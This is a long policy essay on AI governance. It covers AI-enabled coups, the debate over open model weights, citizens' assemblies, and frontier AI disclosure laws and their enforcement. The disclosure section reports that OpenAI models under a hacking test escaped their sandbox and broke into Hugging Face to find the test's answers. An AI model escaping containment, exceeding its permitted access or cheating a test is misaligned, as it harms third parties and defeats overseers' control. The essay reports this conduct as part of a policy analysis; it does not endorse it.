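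They recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to powerful capabilities so that none has a monopoly. An AI trained this way could refuse an unlawful order, as the soldiers in Moscow did, unless officials had already used a vague safety law to have it retrained, as Dwarkesh Patel fears they might.

No one has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about future systems. Armies still depend heavily on people, and a usurper would need to control streets and barracks as well as computers. A plotter would also have to trust the AI more than an ordinary ruler does, because the plotter would already have removed the people who could have stopped it if it turned out to have its own aims. These are reasons to think an AI coup would be difficult today, but they weaken as armies buy more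 autonomous weapons. The danger also depends on who has access to the models. Restricting them to a lab's leadership and a few security agencies would make theft by criminals less likely, but it would leave the group with the best opportunity for a coup almost unchecked.

### Open models and Amodei's false choice

Howard proposes giving everyone access to powerful AI models. He reasons that such a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that it will never cause harm. Demanding that guarantee, he argues, will push developers to offer the public only a narrow service, such as a filtered chatbot, while people inside the company keep the full model. Others who want power will try to steal the model, bribe someone for it or take over the company. They would also have reason to capture any licensing board that decided who could build models. Howard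 fears that such a large difference in power between those with the full model and everyone else would end in violence or subservience.

Howard favours publishing models' weights so that security experts, biologists and everyone else can study threats and build defences. Under his proposal, governments would regulate harmful uses, hold people liable for them, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. He points to open-source software, which runs much of the internet and is open for anyone to inspect for flaws. He compares his trust in the public to the Enlightenment-era decision to extend education and the vote.

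This argument about power is serious, but it depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. Publishing a model's weights gives both the same tool at the same time. A software company might fix a flaw within days, but a hospital may take months to install the fix, and developing a vaccine usually takes even longer. An attacker can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards.

Later events have weakened two of Howard's supporting claims. He wrote in 2023 that developing a model could not be harmful, because a model causes no harm until someone uses it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened before any release, so rules that apply only to the products a company sells would not have covered it. He also argued that there was plenty of time, citing a forecast of less than a 1% chance that transformative artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2043. By September 2026 Claude was writing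 most of Anthropic's code, which makes such a low estimate hard to defend.

*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports a long August post in which Amodei called the choice between restriction and openness false. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power regardless of the law, because models improve as developers spend more on them. Some people say instead that regulation concentrates power, and others that wide distribution is the best check on AI. In his view, open models help a little but shift power to whoever has the most chips. He wants rules that address dangerous capabilities, limit the power of frontier labs and still leave room for open models.

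Amodei's company sells access to closed models, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his point about chips is hard to dispute. Someone who downloads a free model might run one copy, while a company with a large data centre could run hundreds of thousands. Howard could fairly answer that one copy is better than none, especially for a researcher who wants to check a lab's claims. A published model also gives users some protection against a company or government that decides to cut them off.

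Regulation can either concentrate power or spread it, depending on which companies it restricts. A pause that bound every leading lab would let smaller ones catch up, while a pause that bound only half of the leading labs would strengthen the others. A licence that cost $10 million would barely affect OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up, whereas a rule that applied only to the largest developers would burden OpenAI and spare the start-up. Amodei says Anthropic has supported policies that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller rivals.

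His alternative still depends on institutions strong enough to constrain the labs. He mentions courts, which can spread power without spreading dangerous models, and supports a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Most of the constraints he wants do not exist yet, so for now keeping a model closed means trusting the people who hold it. Howard's warning about those people applies to Amodei's company too.

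Developers could also wait before publishing a model's weights, and give hospitals, software companies and independent researchers access first. The right delay would depend on the capability, because people can fix some weaknesses much faster than others. The delay could not last for ever. If Ho and colleagues' estimate holds, someone with a few hundred chips could reproduce today's frontier capabilities in under three years, even if the original developer never published anything.

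## Citizens' assemblies and other forms of public deliberation

A few people choose how much danger everyone else will live with, whether a lab publishes its strongest models or keeps them to itself. In the autumn of 2026, Sam Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) thinks most people would refuse that trade if they had any say in it. One way to find out is to give a group of ordinary citizens the time and information to think it through. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something similar for genetic engineering fifty years ago.

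### Asilomar and the Cambridge board

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to halt two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how three working groups of scientists then assessed the hazards. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume under suitable containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into federal guidelines, with four levels of laboratory from P1, the least secure, to P4.

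The scientists deserve credit for stopping before anyone forced them to. But they chose which hazards to discuss, and they focused on laboratory accidents and mostly set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering life.

Cambridge's city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH published its guidelines. Harvard wanted to do P3 experiments there, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban them. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a 2025 history, credits him with treating the research as a matter of municipal public health. That gave the city a legal basis to act, because Massachusetts towns had long had the power to prohibit causes of sickness. Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's public health school, who lived in Brookline, how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean admitted he would sympathise with the mayor.

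In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, and The Harvard Crimson reported that he picked nine laypeople and gave them two months to recommend whether to permit the research. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, according to Cambridge Day. None had done research in biology, though one, Sheldon Krimsky, was a philosopher of science with expertise in science policy.

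The board took more than twice the time Sullivan had allowed. Its members met twice a week, cross-examined experts on both sides, and agreed unanimously that P3 research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra local safeguards. The ordinance that Cambridge City Council passed in February 1977 required, as one of these safeguards, that every institution prepare a manual of its procedures. The council's vote was also unanimous, with even Vellucci in favor. A permanent citizens' committee then took over the monitoring. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*, by the student reporter Erik Dahl (1977), describes the committee hearing advice from three members of the old board in December 1977.

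The Harvard biologists Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, and George Wald, who opposed it, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Wald said it "exercised sober judgement", even though his side had lost. Their agreement is the best evidence that the laypeople coped with the task. The decision also turned out well. Nobody has traced an epidemic to a Cambridge laboratory, and the extra rules did not drive research away, since the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

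Still, this was only one board, and an official had handpicked its members. It also had an easier job than a board on AI would have, because the NIH had already done most of the technical work. The board added a judgement about whether the remaining risk was acceptable to the people living nearby, and on what conditions.

### How an assembly works

Opinion polls are a cheaper way to consult the public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The question wording differed in each poll, which could explain much of the range. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) points out that polls offer only broad indicators of what the public wants.

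A citizens' assembly is meant to find out what people think after they have weighed the arguments. Its members are drawn by lot, learn about an issue, deliberate, and make recommendations or decisions. Landemore (2023) cites an OECD count of close to 600 deliberations of this general kind. Most go through the same six steps, and the people in charge can distort or ignore the result at each one.

A convenor, usually a government, sets the question, which can decide a lot before the members meet. In 2019 the French government asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Members could propose almost any means but were not invited to change the target. Similarly, an AI lab could ask people how its chatbot should discuss politics without asking whether the lab should train its next model. The German-speaking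 region of Belgium reduces this problem by letting a permanent council of citizens choose the topics.

The next step is sortition, or selection by lottery. Organisers write to thousands of random addresses, but only a small share of people volunteer, and volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the population. A second lottery therefore draws the members from the volunteers while meeting quotas. Suppose a town wants 20 members, of whom 8 should be graduates and 10 should be under 45, and that 100 people volunteer:

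| Group | Volunteers | Average seats in a plain lottery | Seats with quotas | Each volunteer's chance with quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates under 45 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 25% |
| Graduates 45 and over | 50 | 10 | 3 | 6% |
| Non-graduates under 45 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 100% |
| Non-graduates 45 and over | 25 | 5 | 7 | 28% |

A plain lottery would select, on average, 14 graduates and only 5 people under 45. The quotas correct this but make people's chances of selection very unequal. Both quotas could also be met with 8 younger graduates, 2 younger non-graduates and 10 older non-graduates, which would give the 50 older graduates no chance. In 2021 Bailey Flanigan and other computer scientists published a method that avoids this by making the lowest chance of selection as high as possible. In this example, it would allocate the seats as shown in the table.

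Quotas only balance the traits that organisers measure. If people who fear AI are more likely to volunteer, an assembly can match the town on age and education and still be more fearful of AI. Britain's 2020 climate assembly dealt with this problem by also balancing its members by how concerned they were about climate change. Recruiters also have to run the lottery honestly. In 2018 Ireland's assembly removed seven replacement members after finding that a recruiter had obtained them through personal contacts. The seven had joined after the assembly's vote on abortion.

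An assembly can also differ from the public by chance. If the public divides 55 to 45, most of a random sample of 101 people would side with the minority about 16% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in Condorcet's jury theorem. A narrow vote in a small assembly is therefore weak evidence of what the public would think, even if nobody cheats.

Experts then brief the members, who discuss the issue in small groups, usually with a trained facilitator. The convenor often chooses the experts and pays the facilitators. Confident speakers can dominate a discussion without anyone intending it. At the end, the members vote on recommendations. The wording matters because a government can accept a recommendation that AI be "safe and transparent" without changing anything.

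Finally, the authority that asked for advice needs to respond to it, but many authorities have no legal duty to reply, and few have a duty to do more than that.

### What became of the advice in Ireland and France

Ireland's citizens' assembly is the best-known success. In 2017, 64% of its voting members backed legal abortion for any reason, subject to limits on the length of pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the assembly's proposals, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

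The wider Irish record is mixed. Ireland's assemblies and an earlier convention that included politicians have led to six referendum questions. Voters approved same-sex marriage, abortion and removing the offence of blasphemy. They rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, and in 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care by large margins. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so we cannot tell from that result whether voters would have accepted the original. Governments have also left other constitutional recommendations without a referendum.

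France's climate convention made 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised that they would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He rejected three immediately. By March 2021, the government had adopted only about 10% unchanged, according to the environmental news site Reporterre. The government claimed a much higher figure because it also counted proposals it had adopted in part. The convention's members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

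A later French convention, on the end of life, had more influence. About three-quarters of its voting members supported some form of assisted dying in 2023, and the National Assembly passed a bill on first reading in May 2025. So neither country has a single adoption rate that could be applied to AI. Both governments acted most readily on a few moral questions where public opinion was already moving, and the French government accepted much less when the proposals were expensive and affected industry. AI safety is more like the climate case in that respect.

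### The labs' experiments

AI companies have also asked the public for advice, mostly about how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Researchers removed duplicates, turned the widely supported statements into principles and trained a research model on them.

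About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. In tests, the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than a comparable model trained on the company's principles, and was about as good at language and mathematics. This suggests that public input need not make a model worse. It is weaker evidence about deliberation, since participants voted on statements and did not have to discuss them with each other.

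Anthropic used one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, in training a released Claude model. In January 2026, it published a new constitution. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, writes that a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a few outside experts, but not from the public. In one week of 2025, the company used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but not what the company should be allowed to build.

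In 2023, OpenAI's programme Democratic Inputs to AI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach would allow. In August 2025 the company reported a survey of more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI accepted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others, using its own rules for deciding which disagreements counted.

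Meta's Community Forums involved much more discussion. In 2022, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, who discussed bullying in virtual reality in small online groups. More than 1,000 people took part in each of two later forums on generative AI. Participants answered a survey, read a briefing, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the survey again. In the first forum on generative AI, majorities in each country said it was acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations to improve their answers, and to seem human, as long as users were told.

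It is hard to identify a decision that Meta made because of the forums. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that the company's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) took the episode as a reminder that a small group still makes such rules in private. Siu helps run the Stanford lab that worked with Meta on the forums, so she had no obvious reason to play down their influence.

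In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people agree. British participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a public question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose a winner through a simulated vote. Members then criticised the winner, and the system revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers found the same pattern in an online assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

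The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the 56% figure does not show that the system beats a skilled facilitator. The study was also not tied to any public decision. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that assemblies are valuable partly because they build the capacities citizens need for democracy. People who write down an opinion and wait for software to find the compromise may get less practice in using those capacities.

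Taiwan gave AI a smaller role. In 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent deepfake advertisements. Audrey Tang, then the minister, says organisers chose 447 people to mirror the population and seated them at virtual tables of ten. AI software showed transcripts, prompted quiet members to speak and cut off interruptions after five seconds. Tang says each table put forward only ideas that everyone there could live with. Within months Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements.

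This is probably the clearest case of deliberation on AI leading to a binding rule, though most accounts of it come from Tang, and a law against scams would have been popular anyway. Tang says the rule of consent stops the most drastic proposals at the table. That works well for fraud, but if the right policy on frontier models were drastic, such as a long halt to training, one member in ten could block it.

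### How much power changed hands

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for measuring how much power an organisation has handed over. They call it the Democracy Levels framework and modelled it on the levels of automation in self-driving cars:

- L0: the organisation decides alone.
- L1: a democratic process informs the decision, and the organisation interprets the result as it likes.
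- L2: the process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the organisation vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed in advance.
- L3: the result is binding if it is feasible and within the process's remit.
- L4: binding processes start automatically when a stated condition is met.
- L5: democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

The table gives the ratings of Ovadya and colleagues where they made one, and applies their definitions to the other cases.

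| Process | What happened to the result | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | One principle reached a released model | L0 moving to L1 | Their rating |
| Meta's Community Forums on AI | Informed company policy | L1 | Their rating |
| Meta's Oversight Board, on single posts | Meta must comply | L4 | Their rating |
| Meta's Oversight Board, on general policy | Advice only | L1 | Their rating |
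| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec | OpenAI adopted some changes | L1 | Their definitions |
| Taiwan's assembly on fraud | Parliament passed a related law | L1 | Their definitions |
| Cambridge review board | City council adopted it | L1 | Their definitions |

The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review Meta's decisions about whether to remove posts, has the highest rating but was never meant to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, by asking whether a process is representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. If an assembly is badly run, letting it make a binding decision could be worse than not holding it at all.

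The scale also does not measure political pressure. Cambridge's board and Meta's forums both rate L1, but the Cambridge council had stopped the research while it waited for an answer, and its members faced voters who had packed the hearings. Ignoring the board would have had serious consequences for the council, while Meta could ignore its forums with almost none.

No lab has gone beyond L1 in decisions about whether to train or release a frontier model. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over power is strongest when a decision substantially affects outsiders who cannot opt out, and they name the safety thresholds for releasing a model as a possible example. Anthropic could move to L2 without a new law by promising to adopt an assembly's definition of acceptable risk unless its board published reasons for a veto. The promise would need some enforcement, because Anthropic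 could otherwise withdraw it, as it withdrew its firm commitment on scaling in February.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, whose epistemic case for democracy relies on the variety of people's perspectives, has a more ambitious plan with Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments. It appeared on 23 September, eleven days after Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman agreed. Both men had promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems. Landemore and Tang argue that the race will continue anyway, because each lab fears the others and each government fears its rival.

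Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but surer meal, the stag escapes. The stag stands for enough time to make frontier AI safe, and the hare stands for the lead a lab or country gains by racing. They give no numbers, but these would fit their description. The first number in each cell is lab A's payoff and the second is lab B's.

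| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A does best by slowing down too. If B races, A does best by racing. Both outcomes are stable, and the one that occurs depends on trust. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down gives A an average of 4*q* and racing gives 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A should slow down when

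$$4q>q+2,\qquad\text{that is, when } q>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

Trust gets harder as the number of labs grows. Suppose lab A has five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them racing would ruin the slowdown. To be roughly two-thirds sure that none will race, A must be about 92% sure of each, because 0.92 to the fifth power is roughly two-thirds.

Landemore and Tang think the labs could slow down without a world government forcing them to, but would need assurance, which requires both verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. Evaluators could provide the verification. But if a lab hires the evaluators and writes the thresholds they apply, their findings will not reassure a competitor, let alone the Chinese government. An assembly drawn by lot from the whole world would belong to no lab or state. It would also be hard to bribe in advance, since nobody would know who its members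 would be.

The model depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 5 instead of 3, A should race whatever B does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which more trust does not help. Landemore and Tang say a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. Someone who thinks the danger is small will disagree. In September President Trump rejected a slowdown because, as Hendrix quotes him, "whoever wins AI, wins." If he meant it, the American government is not playing a stag hunt, and a trusted witness would not persuade it to slow down.

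Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, offers the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. The treaty phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and Tang argues that managers changed refrigerants only after it set a deadline. But the protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. It worked through pressure as well as assurance, and an agreement on AI might need both.

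It is also unclear why governments would trust a global assembly as a witness. A hundred people who mirrored the world's population would include about 17 from China and 4 from the United States. The US government might dismiss the result for that reason, and Chinese members could not safely contradict their government. Ordinary citizens also cannot tell by looking at a data centre whether a lab is keeping its promise. They would have to rely on inspectors, so the assembly would add credibility mainly if it could choose the inspectors and question them in public. It seems better suited to saying what pace and how much risk people would accept. Tang would not slow everything. In a Japanese television interview that month, Tang said translation tools should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for systems beyond our understanding should go to safer uses (Tang, 2026, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS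 Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*).

In August Landemore had proposed a three-tier process that could start sooner. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft global constitution within months. Citizens would then revise it through online deliberation. National assemblies, referendums and a final global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, would come last and could replace the earlier drafts. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for flouting.

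Under Landemore's plan, the labs' own models would be the first to summarise what humanity thinks of the labs. She recognises the problem and cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Using several models and publishing their disagreements would help a little, but it would help more to let an outside body check the summaries against the original answers.

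Parts of a global process already exist. A pilot global assembly met online around the 2021 UN climate conference, and Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe the creation of a lasting one, with an initial focus on climate. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign seeks to make citizen deliberation part of international talks on AI, but neither the campaign nor the assembly has any authority over AI labs.

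### Objections and replies

Assemblies are slow. Cambridge's board took about five months, and in late 2025 the leading labs were only about four months apart. An assembly that began work when a lab finished a model might not report until after the next one was released.

The most convincing reply is that assemblies should make only some of the decisions. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, a post from August 2026, argues that they are well suited to judging how much risk is acceptable but badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident. It proposes that in an emergency, officials act quickly within limits an assembly has already set. For example, citizens might let a regulator suspend a model for 30 days without a hearing, provided it published its reasons and could not renew the order alone. These conditions would also guard against permanent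 emergency powers. The limits would become outdated as models improved, so an assembly would have to meet again every year or two. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* goes further and treats a slight delay as an advantage, because it leaves time to consider safety. This is true when the decision is whether to release a risky model, but a dangerous flaw has to be repaired quickly.

A second complaint is that consulting the public without giving it any power can be worse than not consulting it, because a company can then claim public support for what it already planned to do. Essays summarised in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describe government websites in the United States and Singapore that risked attracting plenty of engagement but giving it little influence. The lab experiments fit this description fairly well. A law could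 require a lab or regulator to answer each recommendation within, say, three months, and to give reasons for every refusal. The lab or regulator could still refuse, but the law would satisfy two of Bovens's three conditions for accountability (information and debate) and leave the third, consequences, to legislators and voters.

Whoever chooses the experts who inform a citizens' assembly may be able to determine its conclusion. One proposal, in Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would have 100 citizens choose among constitutions for AI after three months of training. Experts in government and industry would compile the training material, and the government's AI testing centre would probably vet it, even though the citizens are meant to check the power of these same groups. The citizens could also choose only from existing drafts, some of them written by the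 labs.

Assemblies can reduce the problem by letting opposing sides each nominate experts, publishing all the material and allowing members to call extra witnesses. Cambridge's board heard both sides, much as a jury would. But one side may still present its case better. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, and a frontier lab could afford even better presenters. Organisers also have views. According to Chwalisz, in *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore served on the governance committee of the French end-of-life convention. She is also a leading advocate of giving such bodies more power.

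Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, raises an objection that better procedures cannot answer. *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) argues that a binding assembly requires everyone outside it to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. Deliberation is meant to change the members' minds, and once it does, they are no longer just like the rest of the public, as supporters say they are. Suppose 40% of the public would accept a two-year pause in frontier training, and support within an assembly rises from 40% to 65% after a month of briefings. The other citizens have not heard the arguments, and 60% of them still oppose the pause. If the assembly's vote becomes law, most people must obey a rule they oppose, without having been persuaded of the reasons for it.

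This resembles the objection democrats raise against experts, and it applies even if the assembly is right. Landemore can reply that citizens already defer to elected politicians, whom they rarely watch closely and who resemble them much less than assembly members do. Mansbridge, a political scientist at Harvard, describes her aim as putting ordinary citizens at the centre of government in place of the extraordinary ones who win elections. But voters can dismiss a politician who ignores them, while nobody can punish an assembly's members for a bad decision once they have gone home.

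Tang accepts part of the criticism. Even an assembly of 10,000 would leave out almost everyone on Earth, so Tang wants other places where uninvited people can take part and pass what they know to the members. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on lotteries and deliberation, and too little on the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Parties, unions and churches can continue to put pressure on a lab for years after an assembly has dissolved.

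Lafont would use assemblies to challenge a government, warn the public about a neglected issue or show people where their opinions might change if they knew more, but she would leave the decision to the wider public. Ireland's practice is fairly close to this, since its assembly started a national debate about abortion before the country voted. The referendums of 2024 show why the public vote matters, because voters could reject what was proposed. A global assembly on AI could not end in such a vote, because there is no global electorate. It would have to persuade national legislatures to adopt its recommendations, and most of those legislatures would represent citizens who had never heard of it.

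## Disclosure laws, outside evaluators and whistleblowers

Citizens can judge a lab's decisions only if they find out about them. Disclosure should help in three steps: someone reports a fact, someone competent reads the report, and someone with the power to act on it does.

Los Angeles County introduced a very simple form of disclosure in 1998, when it began requiring restaurants to post their hygiene grades where diners could see them. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20%. The law scholar Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and concluded that the apparent effect came from an earlier salmonella outbreak. So it is hard to be sure that disclosure works even when everybody can understand the information and act on it.

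AI safety reports are much harder to understand than a letter grade, and officials with the power to act do not always understand what people tell them. From 2000 the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. The commission's staff opened inquiries but never checked with a third party whether Madoff's trades had taken place, and the fraud lasted until December 2008. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, can recognise a dangerous model, but Rost points out that they can't make a lab change it or hold it back.

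Suppose labs report 90% of serious problems, and officials understand half of the reported problems and can act on 30% of those they understand. Officials would then correct 13.5% of serious problems (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3). If labs reported every serious problem, this would rise to only 15%, while doubling the share of understood problems that officials can act on would raise it to 27%.

### The hack that OpenAI did not have to report

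The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of OpenAI models' hacking skills. According to a California Assembly analysis, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software between their isolated test environment and the internet. They escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into part of its systems to look for them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

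California's disclosure law for frontier models, SB 53, had been in force since January, but the state said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

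According to another California Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed an earlier draft by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. That was probably a mistake, because a regulator can learn from a near miss before anybody gets hurt. The amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first proposed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom was wrong to reject it in favour of a narrower law. OpenAI initially opposed SB 53. In August 2025, it sent a letter asking California to treat a company as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI 2025). A year later, after a hack, it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026).

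In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revive parts of the bill he vetoed (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced "next steps" towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A lower reporting threshold would help, but it would not have helped during the attack, because OpenAI had not noticed the attack and so could not report it.

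### What labs must publish and report

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows SB 53 closely. Illinois has passed a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. In Europe, a lab can meet its duties under the AI Act by following the safety and security chapter of a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to companies that don't sign.

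| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Safety chapter of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Much the same companies | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
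| What the public sees | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What officials see | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports, at a new office in the state's financial regulator | The full framework, a detailed report on each model, and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
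| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every 26 minutes, so California's fine would barely affect it. In Europe, the same lab could face a fine of $600 million. The EU Code also requires labs to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days, even if no one dies. This rule might have covered the attack on Hugging Face, though that is less certain because one of the models involved was unreleased.

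California discloses more to the public than Europe does, but keeps much of what labs report confidential. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and employees' reports from the public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents. Labs send this office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify, according to the text quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

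The office is better known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes, so it needs people who can understand these reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), by researchers assembled by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to manage risk but checks their claims. The later jobs of the report's contributors also show how few people have the right expertise. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, OpenAI. These moves give the state some knowledge of its own, but they also mean that the people checking the labs may later want to work for them.

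### The first attempts at enforcement

SB 53 requires large labs to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Fortune (2026) reported that the state would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

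No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows a weakness in the law, because a lab is harder to catch breaking its own framework if that framework is vague.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, relying on the state's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He may have chosen these laws because SB 53 offers only fines.

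Disclosure still mattered to the case. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people when it promised careful monitoring and secure tests, and he could not have argued this if the company had published nothing. The danger is that other labs will respond by promising less.

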